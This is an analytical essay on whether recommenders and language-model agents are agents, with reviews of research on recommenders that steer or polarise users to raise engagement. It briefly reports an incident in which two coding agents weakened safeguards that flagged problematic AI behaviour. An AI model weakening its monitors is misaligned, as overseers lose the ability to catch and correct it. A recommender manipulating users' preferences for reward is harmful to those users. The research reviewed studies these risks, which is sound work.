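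The other four systems fail this test. PageRank doesn't learn, and Ringo doesn't learn what its suggestions lead to. Twitter's models learn to predict the reactions to each post, much as AlexNet learns to predict labels. LinUCB did well on other tests, but it is a bandit system, and Butlin holds that bandit systems aren't generally agents because the situation they act in doesn't change in response to what they do. LinUCB explores, but it doesn't learn to use the effects its choices have on readers.

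Butlin also argues, against Kenton and colleagues, that a policy that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from learning of the right kind. On his view, YouTube's deployed recommender is therefore an agent even between releases. Kenton and colleagues usually treat the learning process as the agent, because only it would adapt to a change.

Engineers could train a second model to copy YouTube's recommender by showing it what the original recommends in each situation. If the copy were perfect, every viewer would get the same videos from both, but this emphasis on history has the odd implication that only the original would be an agent. Butlin accepts this because the copy's training took no account of what recommendations lead to. This is a reasonable view about how to explain the two models, but it makes agency a poor guide to how a recommender will affect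 people, since both models would affect them in the same way.

Butlin's account answers the complaint that the designers chose the goal. Google chose the reward, but it didn't choose to show item B. The recommender came to show B because B led to more reward, so we can't explain that choice without mentioning the recommender's own history. Jaeger would presumably say that the reward was still Google's. For Butlin, a goal is a system's "own" if it explains what the system learned to do, while Jaeger requires that the system pursue it on its own behalf. Butlin's sense is more useful for understanding why a viewer saw B, but it gives no reason to think that anything matters to the recommender.

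Even then, the agency is basic, since YouTube's policy did not use a model of the world to search ahead. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which do search ahead in this way can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

A more recent definition gives almost the opposite ranking. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essence of agency, in nature and in machines. Twitter's feed does this in a rudimentary way, because it estimates how a reader would react to many posts that it will never show. YouTube's policy doesn't predict outcomes. Neither definition requires self-maintenance, so people who agree that software can be an agent may still disagree about which software is one.

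### Whether language-model agents are excluded too

If these arguments show that recommenders were never agents, most of them also show that language-model agents aren't agents. Jaeger argues that language models can't set their own goals because people built them for a task, however general. Giving a model tools and letting it work for hours doesn't affect the argument, since somebody still assigns the task and pays for the computer. Figà-Talamanca also excludes existing generative AI. He allows that several AI systems working together might one day have functional unity, but then the agent would be the group, not its members.

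The arguments from intention are less clear-cut. Van Lier leaves open whether language models are agents, and asks whether they can decide anything without a prompt or choose not to answer. Someone who follows Davidson might distinguish language-model agents from recommenders, because a language-model agent can write down an aim and a plan and then act on them, while a recommender has nothing comparable that could count as its reason. But it is hard to say whether the written plan is an intention, because Davidson also requires a whole network of beliefs and desires.

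Neither YouTube's recommender nor the systems that companies now sell as agents maintain themselves, and people chose the goals of both. If either fact makes the recommender a mere tool, it makes those systems mere tools too, so we can't use either fact to identify when software became agentic.

Butlin's distinction between agents and other software doesn't depend on how recent the software is. By his criterion, YouTube's recommender of 2018 was an agent, but the basic form of PaLM, a language model that Google announced four years later, was not. Language models that have only learned to predict the next word aren't agents in his view, because during training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Many companies then train their models further by reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole sequence of outputs. Butlin mentions this kind of training without saying whether it makes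 a model an agent, but it seems to supply what he finds missing. A language model that has learned in this way to complete long tasks would therefore be an agent for the same reason as YouTube's recommender.

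## Agency as planning and choosing tools

Unlike Butlin, many engineers who work on recommenders see a sharp difference between YouTube's recommender and a language model that can complete long tasks. In papers from 2025 and 2026, they reserve "agentic" for a system that keeps track of a task, plans the steps, chooses its own tools, checks the results and decides when to stop. On this view, recommenders became agentic only when people began to build them around language models. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* found about 30 papers on such recommenders from 2024 and about 90 from 2025.

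### Observe, plan, act, verify

*The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with planning, memory and tools, such as a web search or a stock database. The agent repeatedly observes the situation, plans what to do next, acts, and checks whether the action helped, until it judges that it has reached the goal or can do nothing more.

This test excludes a lot of software that uses language models. A model that answers "Recommend me a movie" with a list of titles is not an agent, because it answers in one pass without looking up the user's history or adjusting to their reaction. Giving the model search results doesn't make it an agent if the program always searches once and then answers. A longer process also fails the test if a developer fixed the order of the steps in advance.

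All five systems fail this test. Twitter's feed, for example, goes through the same steps for every request. But the definition partly guarantees this result, because Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo were defining agents that have a language model at their core, and none of the five has one. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo also use "agent" more loosely elsewhere, in a definition of a multi-agent system that counts a "database stub", a simple stand-in for a database, as one of the agents. It is more useful to ask what the abilities in their test add to a recommender than whether the five systems pass.

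### Planning a film night

Suppose six people, one of them aged ten, want to watch a film together on Saturday at 8:00 and must finish by 10:00. They have one streaming subscription and want a film none of them has seen.

A conventional recommender usually works in stages, which Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Recommendation Paradigms*, call recall, ranking and re-ranking. The evening might go like this:

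1. Someone opens the streaming app. The request includes the account's viewing history but nothing about Saturday.
2. In the recall stage, several models pick a few hundred candidates from the catalogue.
3. Ranking models score the candidates by how likely this account is to watch them.
4. The re-ranking stage adjusts the order, for example to add variety.
5. The app shows the list, and its work on the request is over.

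The person then checks running times and age ratings, asks the others what they have seen, and searches again if nothing suits.

With a language-model agent, the same evening might go like this:

1. The person describes the plan in a few sentences. The agent asks which streaming service they have.
2. It writes down the conditions and a plan, which is to find candidates, check them and propose one.
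3. It calls the streaming service's recommender and gets 20 films.
4. It looks up the details. Eight of the films are short enough, and three of those suit a ten-year-old, but someone in the group has seen each of the three.
5. It changes the plan and searches for older films. It finds one that lasts 95 minutes and meets the other conditions.
6. It proposes the film, adds it to everyone's calendar once the person agrees, and stops.

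The second version still uses the conventional recommender, as a tool that the agent calls in step 3. The first version also had a loop of planning, checking and trying again, but the person ran it.

A streaming app with filters for length, age rating and films already seen might have led to the same choice, but a developer would have had to think of each filter beforehand. The agent could also handle a condition nobody had built a filter for, such as a film set in the town where the group is going on holiday. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo accept that a simpler recommender may be good enough for a single, well-defined request with a fixed set of candidates.

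### What agents could do in late 2026

Agents now complete some much larger jobs than planning a film night. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

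OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Success also varied with the kind of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

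So agents can now get through long tasks in which they have to respond to what they find, but they often still share control with people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents also rarely did high-level planning. They mostly worked out how to do a task after a researcher had decided it was worth doing, much as the film-night agent chose a film but didn't suggest having a film night.

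### Modules that improve themselves

Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Alibaba, propose a different test. They want to turn some of the modules in a recommendation pipeline into agents, provided that a module meets three conditions:

- It forms a closed loop: it observes a situation, makes a decision that the system carries out, and gets feedback that can change it.
- Engineers can evaluate it separately from the rest of the pipeline.
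- Its decisions can evolve, for example through changes to its settings, its structure or its policy.

A module that only ranks can qualify. It doesn't need a language model or a plan, and it never has to finish anything.

Hu and colleagues consider today's pipelines "static" because, although companies retrain the models, they still need engineers to improve the system as a whole by diagnosing failures, thinking of changes and testing them. In their design, some agents would serve users while others studied the logs and proposed new versions. Reinforcement learning could make simple choices, such as setting a threshold or a learning rate. For larger redesigns, a language model would write candidate versions in code, and the system would keep the ones that did well in tests. Hu and colleagues only outline this design and report no experiments with it.

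The contextual bandit LinUCB already meets their conditions. It shows an article, sees whether the visitor clicks and revises its policy, and Li and colleagues evaluated it on its own, using Yahoo's logs. YouTube's recommender probably meets them too if its learning process counts as part of the module. PageRank doesn't, because it gets no feedback on its rankings. The thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up also meets them, since anyone can evaluate it by reading the temperature at 7:00. These conditions may be a sensible guide to redesigning a pipeline, but they don't explain why a recommender would be more of an agent than a thermostat.

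The two proposals differ on LinUCB because they concern different loops. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo are interested in a loop within a task, where the result of one step determines the next, as in the film-night agent. In Hu and colleagues' loop, the results of many requests change how the module handles later ones, as happens across visitors in LinUCB.

### Bandits have loops, and older software planned

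Since LinUCB already ran in a closed loop, a loop can't be what separates language-model agents from earlier software.

Planning separates today's AI agents from the five systems, none of which works out a sequence of steps. But planning software is much older than language models. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues note in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) that traditional software agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that people had explicitly programmed. Like Botti, they regard "agentic" as mostly a new label for an established field. The chess computer Deep Blue also searched through sequences of moves before choosing one. Defining agency as requiring planning would therefore exclude YouTube's recommender, but it wouldn't make software agents a recent invention.

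Anything new about language-model agents must lie elsewhere, most likely in an open-ended set of actions, a task that persists from step to step, generality, or control over when to stop.

### An open-ended set of actions

A tool-using agent differs from earlier recommenders in the kinds of action it can choose, not in the number of options it has. An agent that has ten tools and takes five steps can use them in 10⁵, or 100,000, different sequences. YouTube's recommender chose from millions of videos every time, but all it could do was nominate videos. *Autonomous Information Seeking* lists many kinds of action for an agentic recommender, including asking a question, browsing the web, filtering candidates and making a reservation.

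A developer still has to supply the tools, so an agent with three tools also has a limited repertoire. The limit is much weaker when one of them lets the agent write and run code, because it can then make its own tools. This ability can cause harm. EconoTimes also mentions an OpenAI incident report from October, in which two of the company's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. YouTube's recommender could nominate a harmful video, but it could not alter the software that monitored it.

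The most important practical difference between recommenders and current agents is probably that people can list everything a recommender might do, even if the list is very long, but can't do so for an agent that writes code.

### Keeping hold of a task

A language model doesn't remember the film night by itself. As Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo explain, it processes each query independently unless someone adds a memory. They write one step of an agent's work as

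oₜ = f(iₜ, ω)

Here iₜ is the latest input, ω is what the agent has retrieved from its memory, oₜ is the output, and f is the policy, which combines the model and its tools. The task persists because a program around the model stores notes about the task and puts the relevant ones into the next prompt.

A developer might decide how long the notes last. In one scheme that Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe, the chance of keeping a note after t hours is e^(−λt), and the program deletes the note when that chance falls below a threshold. With their example values, λ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.10, a note lasts about 46 hours. If someone mentioned the ten-year-old on Wednesday evening, the agent would have deleted the note by Saturday.

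The language model in this arrangement resembles a deployed ranker, which also stays fixed while its inputs change. People who say the agent remembers its task are counting the surrounding program as part of the agent. That is reasonable, but they should then be willing to count YouTube's learning process as part of the recommender.

The two systems still differ in what they store. YouTube's user state summarised what a viewer had done, while the film-night agent's notes include what it still has to do, which is why it searched again when the first 20 films didn't work out. Storing an unfinished task isn't enough for agency, though. An airline's website can hold a half-completed booking and show which steps remain, and few people would call it an agent. The film-night agent also plans the remaining steps and then takes them.

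### Generality

Perhaps the most obvious difference is that a recommender does one job, while the same language model could plan the film night, write a program and summarise a contract.

However, generality doesn't fit well with the rest of the view. The model that answers "Recommend me a movie" in one pass can also answer questions about law or cooking, yet Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo say it isn't an agent. A system that had only film tools and could only plan film nights would count as an agent in their sense. So generality, which comes from the language model and not from the loop, is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency as they define it.

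Generality may still matter indirectly, because it helps an agent cope with surprises. If the streaming service is down on Saturday, a general model can suggest borrowing a DVD or playing a game instead.

### Checking results and stopping

LinUCB never finishes, because its objective is to maximise clicks and no number of clicks would complete it. The film-night agent has a goal it can reach, so it makes sense for it to stop. This seems to be a difference in their goals rather than in how much agency they have, since a gardener who looks after a park year after year never finishes either.

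Some simple software decides when to stop. The program that computes PageRank repeats its calculation, compares the new values with the old ones, and stops when they barely differ. In a limited sense it acts, verifies and stops, but it isn't an agent under any engineering definition. Its developers specified exactly what counts as finished, whereas the film-night agent has to judge whether a particular film suits a ten-year-old.

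The usefulness of that judgement depends on what the agent checks against. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo later tested several arrangements of language-model calls on a small ranking task, using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. For each question, the model received a shopper's purchase history and ten products, including the one the shopper bought next. They scored the rankings with a measure that equals 1 if the right product always comes first.

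For 400 typical shoppers, a single model call scored 0.720. When a second call criticised the ranking and the first model revised it, the score fell to 0.692, at nearly four times the cost. The critic had no outside information, so its criticism could lead the ranker to change a correct answer. The film-night agent's checks are more useful because they use running times from a catalogue.

More elaborate arrangements did help with shoppers whose histories were unusually varied. One used a planner, a summary of the shopper's interests, three rankers and an arbitrator. It raised a similar score, which counts only the top three places, from 0.490 to 0.520 at about five and a half times the cost.

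Most of these arrangements were fixed sequences, so they wouldn't count as agents by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's test. The experiment is better evidence about when extra calls are worth making than about agency. It also shows that adding a step called "verify" doesn't guarantee better results.

### Kind or degree

Taking abilities away from the film-night agent one at a time is one way to test whether agents differ in kind from recommenders. Without the calendar, it can only propose a film. If it can search only once, it can't find others when the first 20 films don't suit. If it can't look up details or ask questions, it has to answer from the prompt, which makes it the one-pass ranker that Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo exclude.

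The biggest change seems to come when the agent can no longer use the last result to choose its next step. But a conventional recommender can also use results this way to a small extent. A developer could add a rule to search again if fewer than three films remain, and nobody would think that one line of code had created an agent. The film-night agent is different because it can respond sensibly to many results for which no developer wrote a rule.

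That is a very large difference, but still one of degree, and researchers in the field often treat it that way. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo write of a "full-on agent", which suggests that there are partial ones. *Autonomous Information Seeking* puts recommenders on a scale of autonomy and notes that many of the newer systems still end by showing a ranked list.

A large difference of degree can justify a separate word, as with "hill" and "mountain". Engineers have a practical reason to want a separate word for the newer systems, since a system that can make bookings, buy things and write code needs different safeguards from one that selects what appears on a page. This supports using "agentic" for the newer systems in engineering, but it doesn't show that the older ones had no agency.

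### Learning between tasks

The older software is often better at learning from experience. LinUCB applies what it learns from one visitor to the next, whereas many language-model agents finish a task with the same model they started with.

Bădică and colleagues explain why. In an older knowledge-based system, a user could add a fact and the system would keep it. A user can also put a new fact in a language model's prompt, but the model uses it only in that session. Changing the model itself requires more training, which is slow and expensive. The film-night agent can adjust when it learns that the group has seen all three films, but its policy stays the same, as a deployed recommender's does when it responds to a viewer's latest click.

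If agency requires adaptation in this sense, then LinUCB is an agent and many language-model agents are not, at least between rounds of training. Defenders of the planning view can reply that a person with severe amnesia can still plan an evening and carry it out. That seems right, and it suggests that agency doesn't require learning across tasks. But then it is also hard to argue that YouTube's deployed recommender isn't an agent because it doesn't learn.

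Some agents do keep notes from one task to the next, such as a record of past attempts or a collection of programs that worked. These agents can improve with experience while the model stays the same. Ringo also improved this way, and in both cases it is equally hard to say whether the policy has changed.

Errors in an agent's notes can also last longer than errors in a bandit's estimates. Suppose a visitor accidentally clicks on the article whose click rate LinUCB estimated at 10% after 99 displays. The estimate rises to 10.9%, but after 900 more displays at the true rate it falls back to 10.1%. If an agent wrongly notes that a guest loves horror films, more film nights won't necessarily correct the error. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo call this "memory drift" and warn that the agent will keep applying the false note until someone corrects it.

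## Whether recommenders steer their users

A recommender that wrongly predicts that someone loves horror films might make the prediction come true. If it fills their page with horror films, they might come to like them, as people sometimes do with things they see often, and click on them more. An agent that wrongly records that a guest loves horror films will also keep suggesting them, but the record itself doesn't change the guest's taste.

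Whether that counts as steering depends on why the recommender showed the films. Three things would have to be true:

- The person changed, compared with how they would have been without the recommendations.
- The change increased the recommender's objective, such as clicks.
- The recommender would have shown something else if the change hadn't increased the objective.

Much influence meets every condition except the last. A radio station that plays jazz because its owner likes it may turn some listeners into jazz fans, who then listen for longer, but the station would have played jazz even if this had not happened.

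Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave that condition a precise form. Let π be the policy that a system actually learned. Let π′ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system "exploits" user tampering if in at least one situation s

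π(s) ≠ π′(s)

This definition is close to the causal test of agency, except that the imagined change is always to cut the link from recommendations to preferences. The definition doesn't require harm, although the word "tampering" suggests it. A recommender would meet it by learning to make people angry, or by learning to hold back clickbait because clickbait makes people like the site less.

### Making people predictable

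The best-known version of the worry that recommenders steer their users comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argued that software trained to get clicks can do so by finding what people already like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suspected that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so feeds might push people towards extremes without anyone at the company intending it.

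Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users for whom predictability pays. (Russell was one of the colleagues.) Suppose a feed offers two videos equally, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0. In their model, the user picks the better one with probability

e^β / (e^β + 1)

where β measures how consistently the user follows their own taste. With β at 1, they pick the better video 73% of the time, and with β at 4, 98% of the time. Average engagement rises from 0.73 to 0.98, although the user likes neither video any more than before.

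More predictable users don't always click more. Someone who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable but never clicks. Russell's argument depends on people becoming more likely to click, not just easier to predict, and only evidence about people can show whether extreme views have that effect.

The argument also requires software that can benefit from a change in its users. Of the five systems, only YouTube's recommender could have favoured an item for its effect on the user, and only if the benefit came within 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to benefit from a change in a viewer's mood, but probably not in their politics.

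Many newer systems don't look even that far ahead. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, companies still typically train their candidate-selection models to predict the next item. Even OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems that use reinforcement learning, are in practice trained to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward.

A myopic recommender can still change people, for better or worse, but the change is a side effect if the recommender's training doesn't reward it.

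### Myopic learners in a longer process

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that selection can again favor learners that change their users, even when every learner is myopic. They call an incentive "present" if changing the users would improve performance. It is "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn to act on it, and "hidden" if not. Making a learner myopic can hide the incentive but does not remove it.

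Their clearest test has no users at all. A learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a learner that always defects gets −½ every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like accepting a lower reward now to change a user in a way that brings a higher reward later. A myopic learner should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

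Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was as myopic as before, but in large populations with frequent replacement, many ended up cooperating. One reason is that replacement depended on results over a longer period than any single learner took into account.

The other reason is that when a learner usually cooperates, its previous move was usually cooperative too, so its cooperative moves tend to coincide with good rewards. This correlation can lead a learner to cooperate even without any copying. In 10 of 30 runs, a myopic learner using Q-learning came to cooperate most of the time, though only from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues had chosen to favour cooperation.

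The remedy was to move the learners to a different copy of the game after every round, so that none benefited from its own investment. Cooperation fell nearly to the level of the ordinary learners. This is good evidence that the behaviour was selected for its effect, because it mostly disappeared once the effect stopped benefiting the learner that caused it.

Their simulated news site is closer to a real recommender but gives weaker evidence. It has ten types of reader and ten types of article, and a small neural network learns to predict which article a reader will click. Two rules make the readers change. Each type of reader becomes more interested in whatever type of article the site puts on top for them. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article.

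Krueger and colleagues ran the site 20 times with population-based training, which kept the most accurate of 20 learners, and 20 times without it. With this training, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed earlier and further. The mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up nearly the whole audience.

The simulation's rules guaranteed that readers would change, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence is the extra change under population-based training. This appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level there was less change than usual. The overall pattern also depended on the types of reader starting out about equally common, and on the audience's makeup changing faster than individual readers' interests. Moving learners between copies of the site made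 no clear difference. Without a working control, it is hard to tell how far the training process selected learners for changing their readers.

Large platforms do something similar to population-based training when they run experiments and use the results to help decide which versions to launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. The experiments typically last between three days and three months.

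Suppose one version of a myopic feed happens to be habit-forming. People in a test usually keep the same version throughout, so the habit will bring that group back more often during the experiment, and the company may launch the version for that reason. The company could therefore end up with a feed that changes people in profitable ways, even though the feed only predicts the next click. This is hypothetical, but if it does happen, the people who approve launches do part of the selecting.

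### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a learner that was not myopic. Their recommender suggests 30 articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. Each of the five users is represented by three numbers, the chances of clicking on an article from each type of source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two types.

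Users change by one rule. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist user doesn't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

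The recommender used a basic form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best policy eventually. With left-wing users, the policy it learned had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked.
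3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often than at the start.

It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed the centrist user what they already liked. It also went through the same three phases with users who had new combinations of numbers.

The result depends heavily on the size of the factor. Suppose it is always 1.1. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, the chance of a click on a left-wing article reaches its maximum, and the expected number of clicks rises to 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95. If the factor is instead 1.01, the first right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks and adds only 0.004 to the chance of a click on each later article. With at most 29 articles to come, the later gains never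 make up for this loss, so the best policy is not to steer the user. The simulation therefore shows what a learner of this kind will do if people react strongly enough, but it can't show that real feeds polarise people.

On that assumption, the evidence of steering is fairly strong. The policy probably wouldn't give up so many early clicks unless doing so led to more clicks later. The centrist user also serves as a comparison, since the rule doesn't affect centrists and the policy didn't use a polarising strategy on them. The definition of tampering suggests a direct test, which is to switch the rule off, train the recommender again and compare the two policies, but Kasirzadeh and Evans relied on the pattern in the policy's behaviour instead.

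Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record. It got a similar number of clicks. They found this worrying, because the learner kept learning the polarising policy when a gentler one would have done about as well. The result could equally mean that polarising people brought little benefit. The comparison isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because the alternative also polarised its users a little, since about three of its ten random recommendations came from the opposing side.

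### Users who adopt convenient tastes

In Carroll and colleagues' model, users' tastes change for a different reason. After each choice, users shift their taste slightly towards what they expect the feed to keep offering, because a taste that is easy to satisfy is more convenient. This idea comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. The model represents tastes as directions on a circle, and most users start near 130°.

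Carroll and colleagues made users near 80° and 270° more predictable than their neighbours, so that a recommender would gain by moving users' tastes there. They then trained one policy to maximise immediate engagement, another to maximise engagement over time, and two more with a penalty for changing users' tastes. The table gives total scores per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Policy | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
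|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Engagement measures how much the chosen items were worth to users, given their tastes at the time. The next column measures the worth of the same items given the tastes users started with. The last column uses the tastes users would have developed if the feed had recommended items at random. Carroll and colleagues treat random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

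The long-term policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It also shifted users' preferences so far that the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Its training did not reward later engagement, so this shift was a side effect. Only the additional shift under the long-term policy looks like steering.

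The penalty largely solved the problem, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would agree.

A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated histories of what users saw and chose. They used this model both to train policies and to evaluate them. It correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but overestimated the unpenalised policy's combined score as 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company could use such a model to compare two recommenders before launch, but shouldn't rely on it to measure how much harm either would do.

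These results depend on assumptions too. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a long-term policy would benefit from changing people, and they note that not every real setting is like that. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

### Longer horizons on real platforms

Chen and colleagues at YouTube ran the best-documented live tests of a reinforcement-learning recommender. The tests don't settle whether it steered anyone, because all the versions compared used the same time horizon for future rewards. Some technical settings mattered about as much as the main improvements. Viewing time fell by 0.66% when the researchers adjusted the training as if viewers saw one video at a time instead of 16, and by 0.52% when they relaxed the cap on how heavily a single record could count.

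The recommender's model of its viewers was also limited. It ignored any recommendation a viewer hadn't clicked, on the assumption that the viewer probably hadn't noticed it. It therefore couldn't represent how a page of alarming headlines might affect someone who clicked on none of them.

Ie and colleagues made the comparison that those tests lacked. For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users got recommendations from a ranker that estimated long-term engagement, while a control group kept the ranker that estimated immediate engagement. Both used the same network design and the same information about users. When someone clicked on a video, the new ranker's training credited it with the engagement it brought at once plus the estimated value of the person's next visit to the home page. Later visits counted for less, by a factor of

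γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

where t₂ − t₁ is the time between visits and c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.5 and c were one day, a visit two days later would count a quarter as much as an immediate one. People who got the new recommendations had sessions with significantly more engagement time.

This is strong evidence that a deployed recommender pursued results over time, since the longer horizon was the main difference. But it isn't evidence that the recommender changed anyone's taste. A video may lead to more viewing because it is the first episode of a series, or because a good recommendation makes people trust the next one. It may also appeal to people who would have watched a lot anyway. The ranker had detailed data on each viewer's history, which reduces that last problem but may not remove it.

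A later test found a much bigger effect over a shorter period. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a policy trained to do well over a whole session with a conventional one-step model on a video platform. The number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds was 15.81% higher with the session-trained policy.

The policy learned from simulated users, and their design makes lasting influence an unlikely explanation for its gains. Each simulated user consists of a fixed description of someone's interests and a list of the latest videos with the person's reactions. Only the list changes during a session, so training could favour variety or good timing, but it couldn't favour a video for giving someone a new long-term interest. A recommender can evidently gain a lot by looking ahead without steering people in the sense that worried Russell.

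The gains are usually much smaller over longer periods. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system designed to increase the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. On the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, 20% of users got its recommendations in November and December 2024. Their average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a gain of that size with millions of additional active users. That can't be right, since 0.021% of a billion people is 210,000.

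The same system had a far larger effect on live streams, where its objective was revenue. Total revenue rose by 38.64% in a test from July to October 2024. People clearly behaved differently, in a way that served the objective. However, the system may have made viewers more willing to spend, or it may have matched them with streamers they were already willing to pay. We can't tell which from revenue alone.

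Sometimes there is direct evidence of better matching. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a test of a new podcast recommendation policy that aimed to increase listeners' activity over 60 days. Waiting 60 days to judge each new show would have been too slow, so the policy used early signs of whether listeners were sticking with it. Six months later, there was enough data to see which shows had kept their listeners. The new policy had apparently recommended those shows more, which would explain most of the benefit without any change in listeners' tastes.

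Software can also aim at later behaviour without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest added predictions of whether people would return to images they had saved, on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, with a larger increase over seven days than on the same day. So a system that only predicts can have a one-week horizon if the records it learns from cover a week.

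### How people change over months

None of those tests lasted long enough to show slow changes in people. Sigerson and colleagues collected a few much longer experiments in which the effect of a ranking change eventually reversed, and these are the best evidence of slow change.

In one of these, Facebook removed some of the quality adjustments from a random group's feed. The most important ones targeted clickbait and pages that exist to show adverts. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube ran roughly the opposite experiment by demoting videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had overtaken the comparison group's.

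Notifications followed the same pattern. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Presumably something about the users changed in each case, such as their trust in the site or their habit of opening it.

These experiments are good evidence that ranking changes people and that the change matters to the company. In the simulations, looking further ahead made recommenders worse for their users, but the experiments count against a simple reading of that result. A feed would favour clickbait if it counted only the first month, but not if it counted two years. Still, people can return to a site every day without being better off for it, so long-term use doesn't measure what is good for them.

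There is less evidence that any policy was selected because of such effects. People at Facebook and YouTube designed the quality adjustments and decided whether to keep them. If they kept an adjustment because of its effects months or years later, the company steered its users towards staying, and the ranking software only carried out the decision.

Reversals seem to be rare. Most of the workshop's participants didn't regard them as a common problem, and in 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But a two-month test would have missed Facebook's two-year result. The participants also said that a ranking change's effect on a social network's daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a one-week test would measure about 15% of the final effect.

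All of these results are about what people do on a platform. Watch time can't show whether someone who watches more political videos has changed their mind. Bail's research suggests that what people see on social media can affect their political views, but it isn't evidence that any recommender chose posts for that purpose.

### An experiment that could settle it

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. Ordinary usage records are a poor substitute. Researchers checked other methods of estimating the long-term effects of advertising against a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, and found that these methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

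A platform could test whether a recommender changes people by randomly assigning volunteers to a myopic or long-term version for six months, then giving everyone the same feed for a few weeks. If the two groups still chose different things from that feed, the recommenders would have changed them and not merely offered them different choices. Surveys before and after could cover beliefs as well as viewing.

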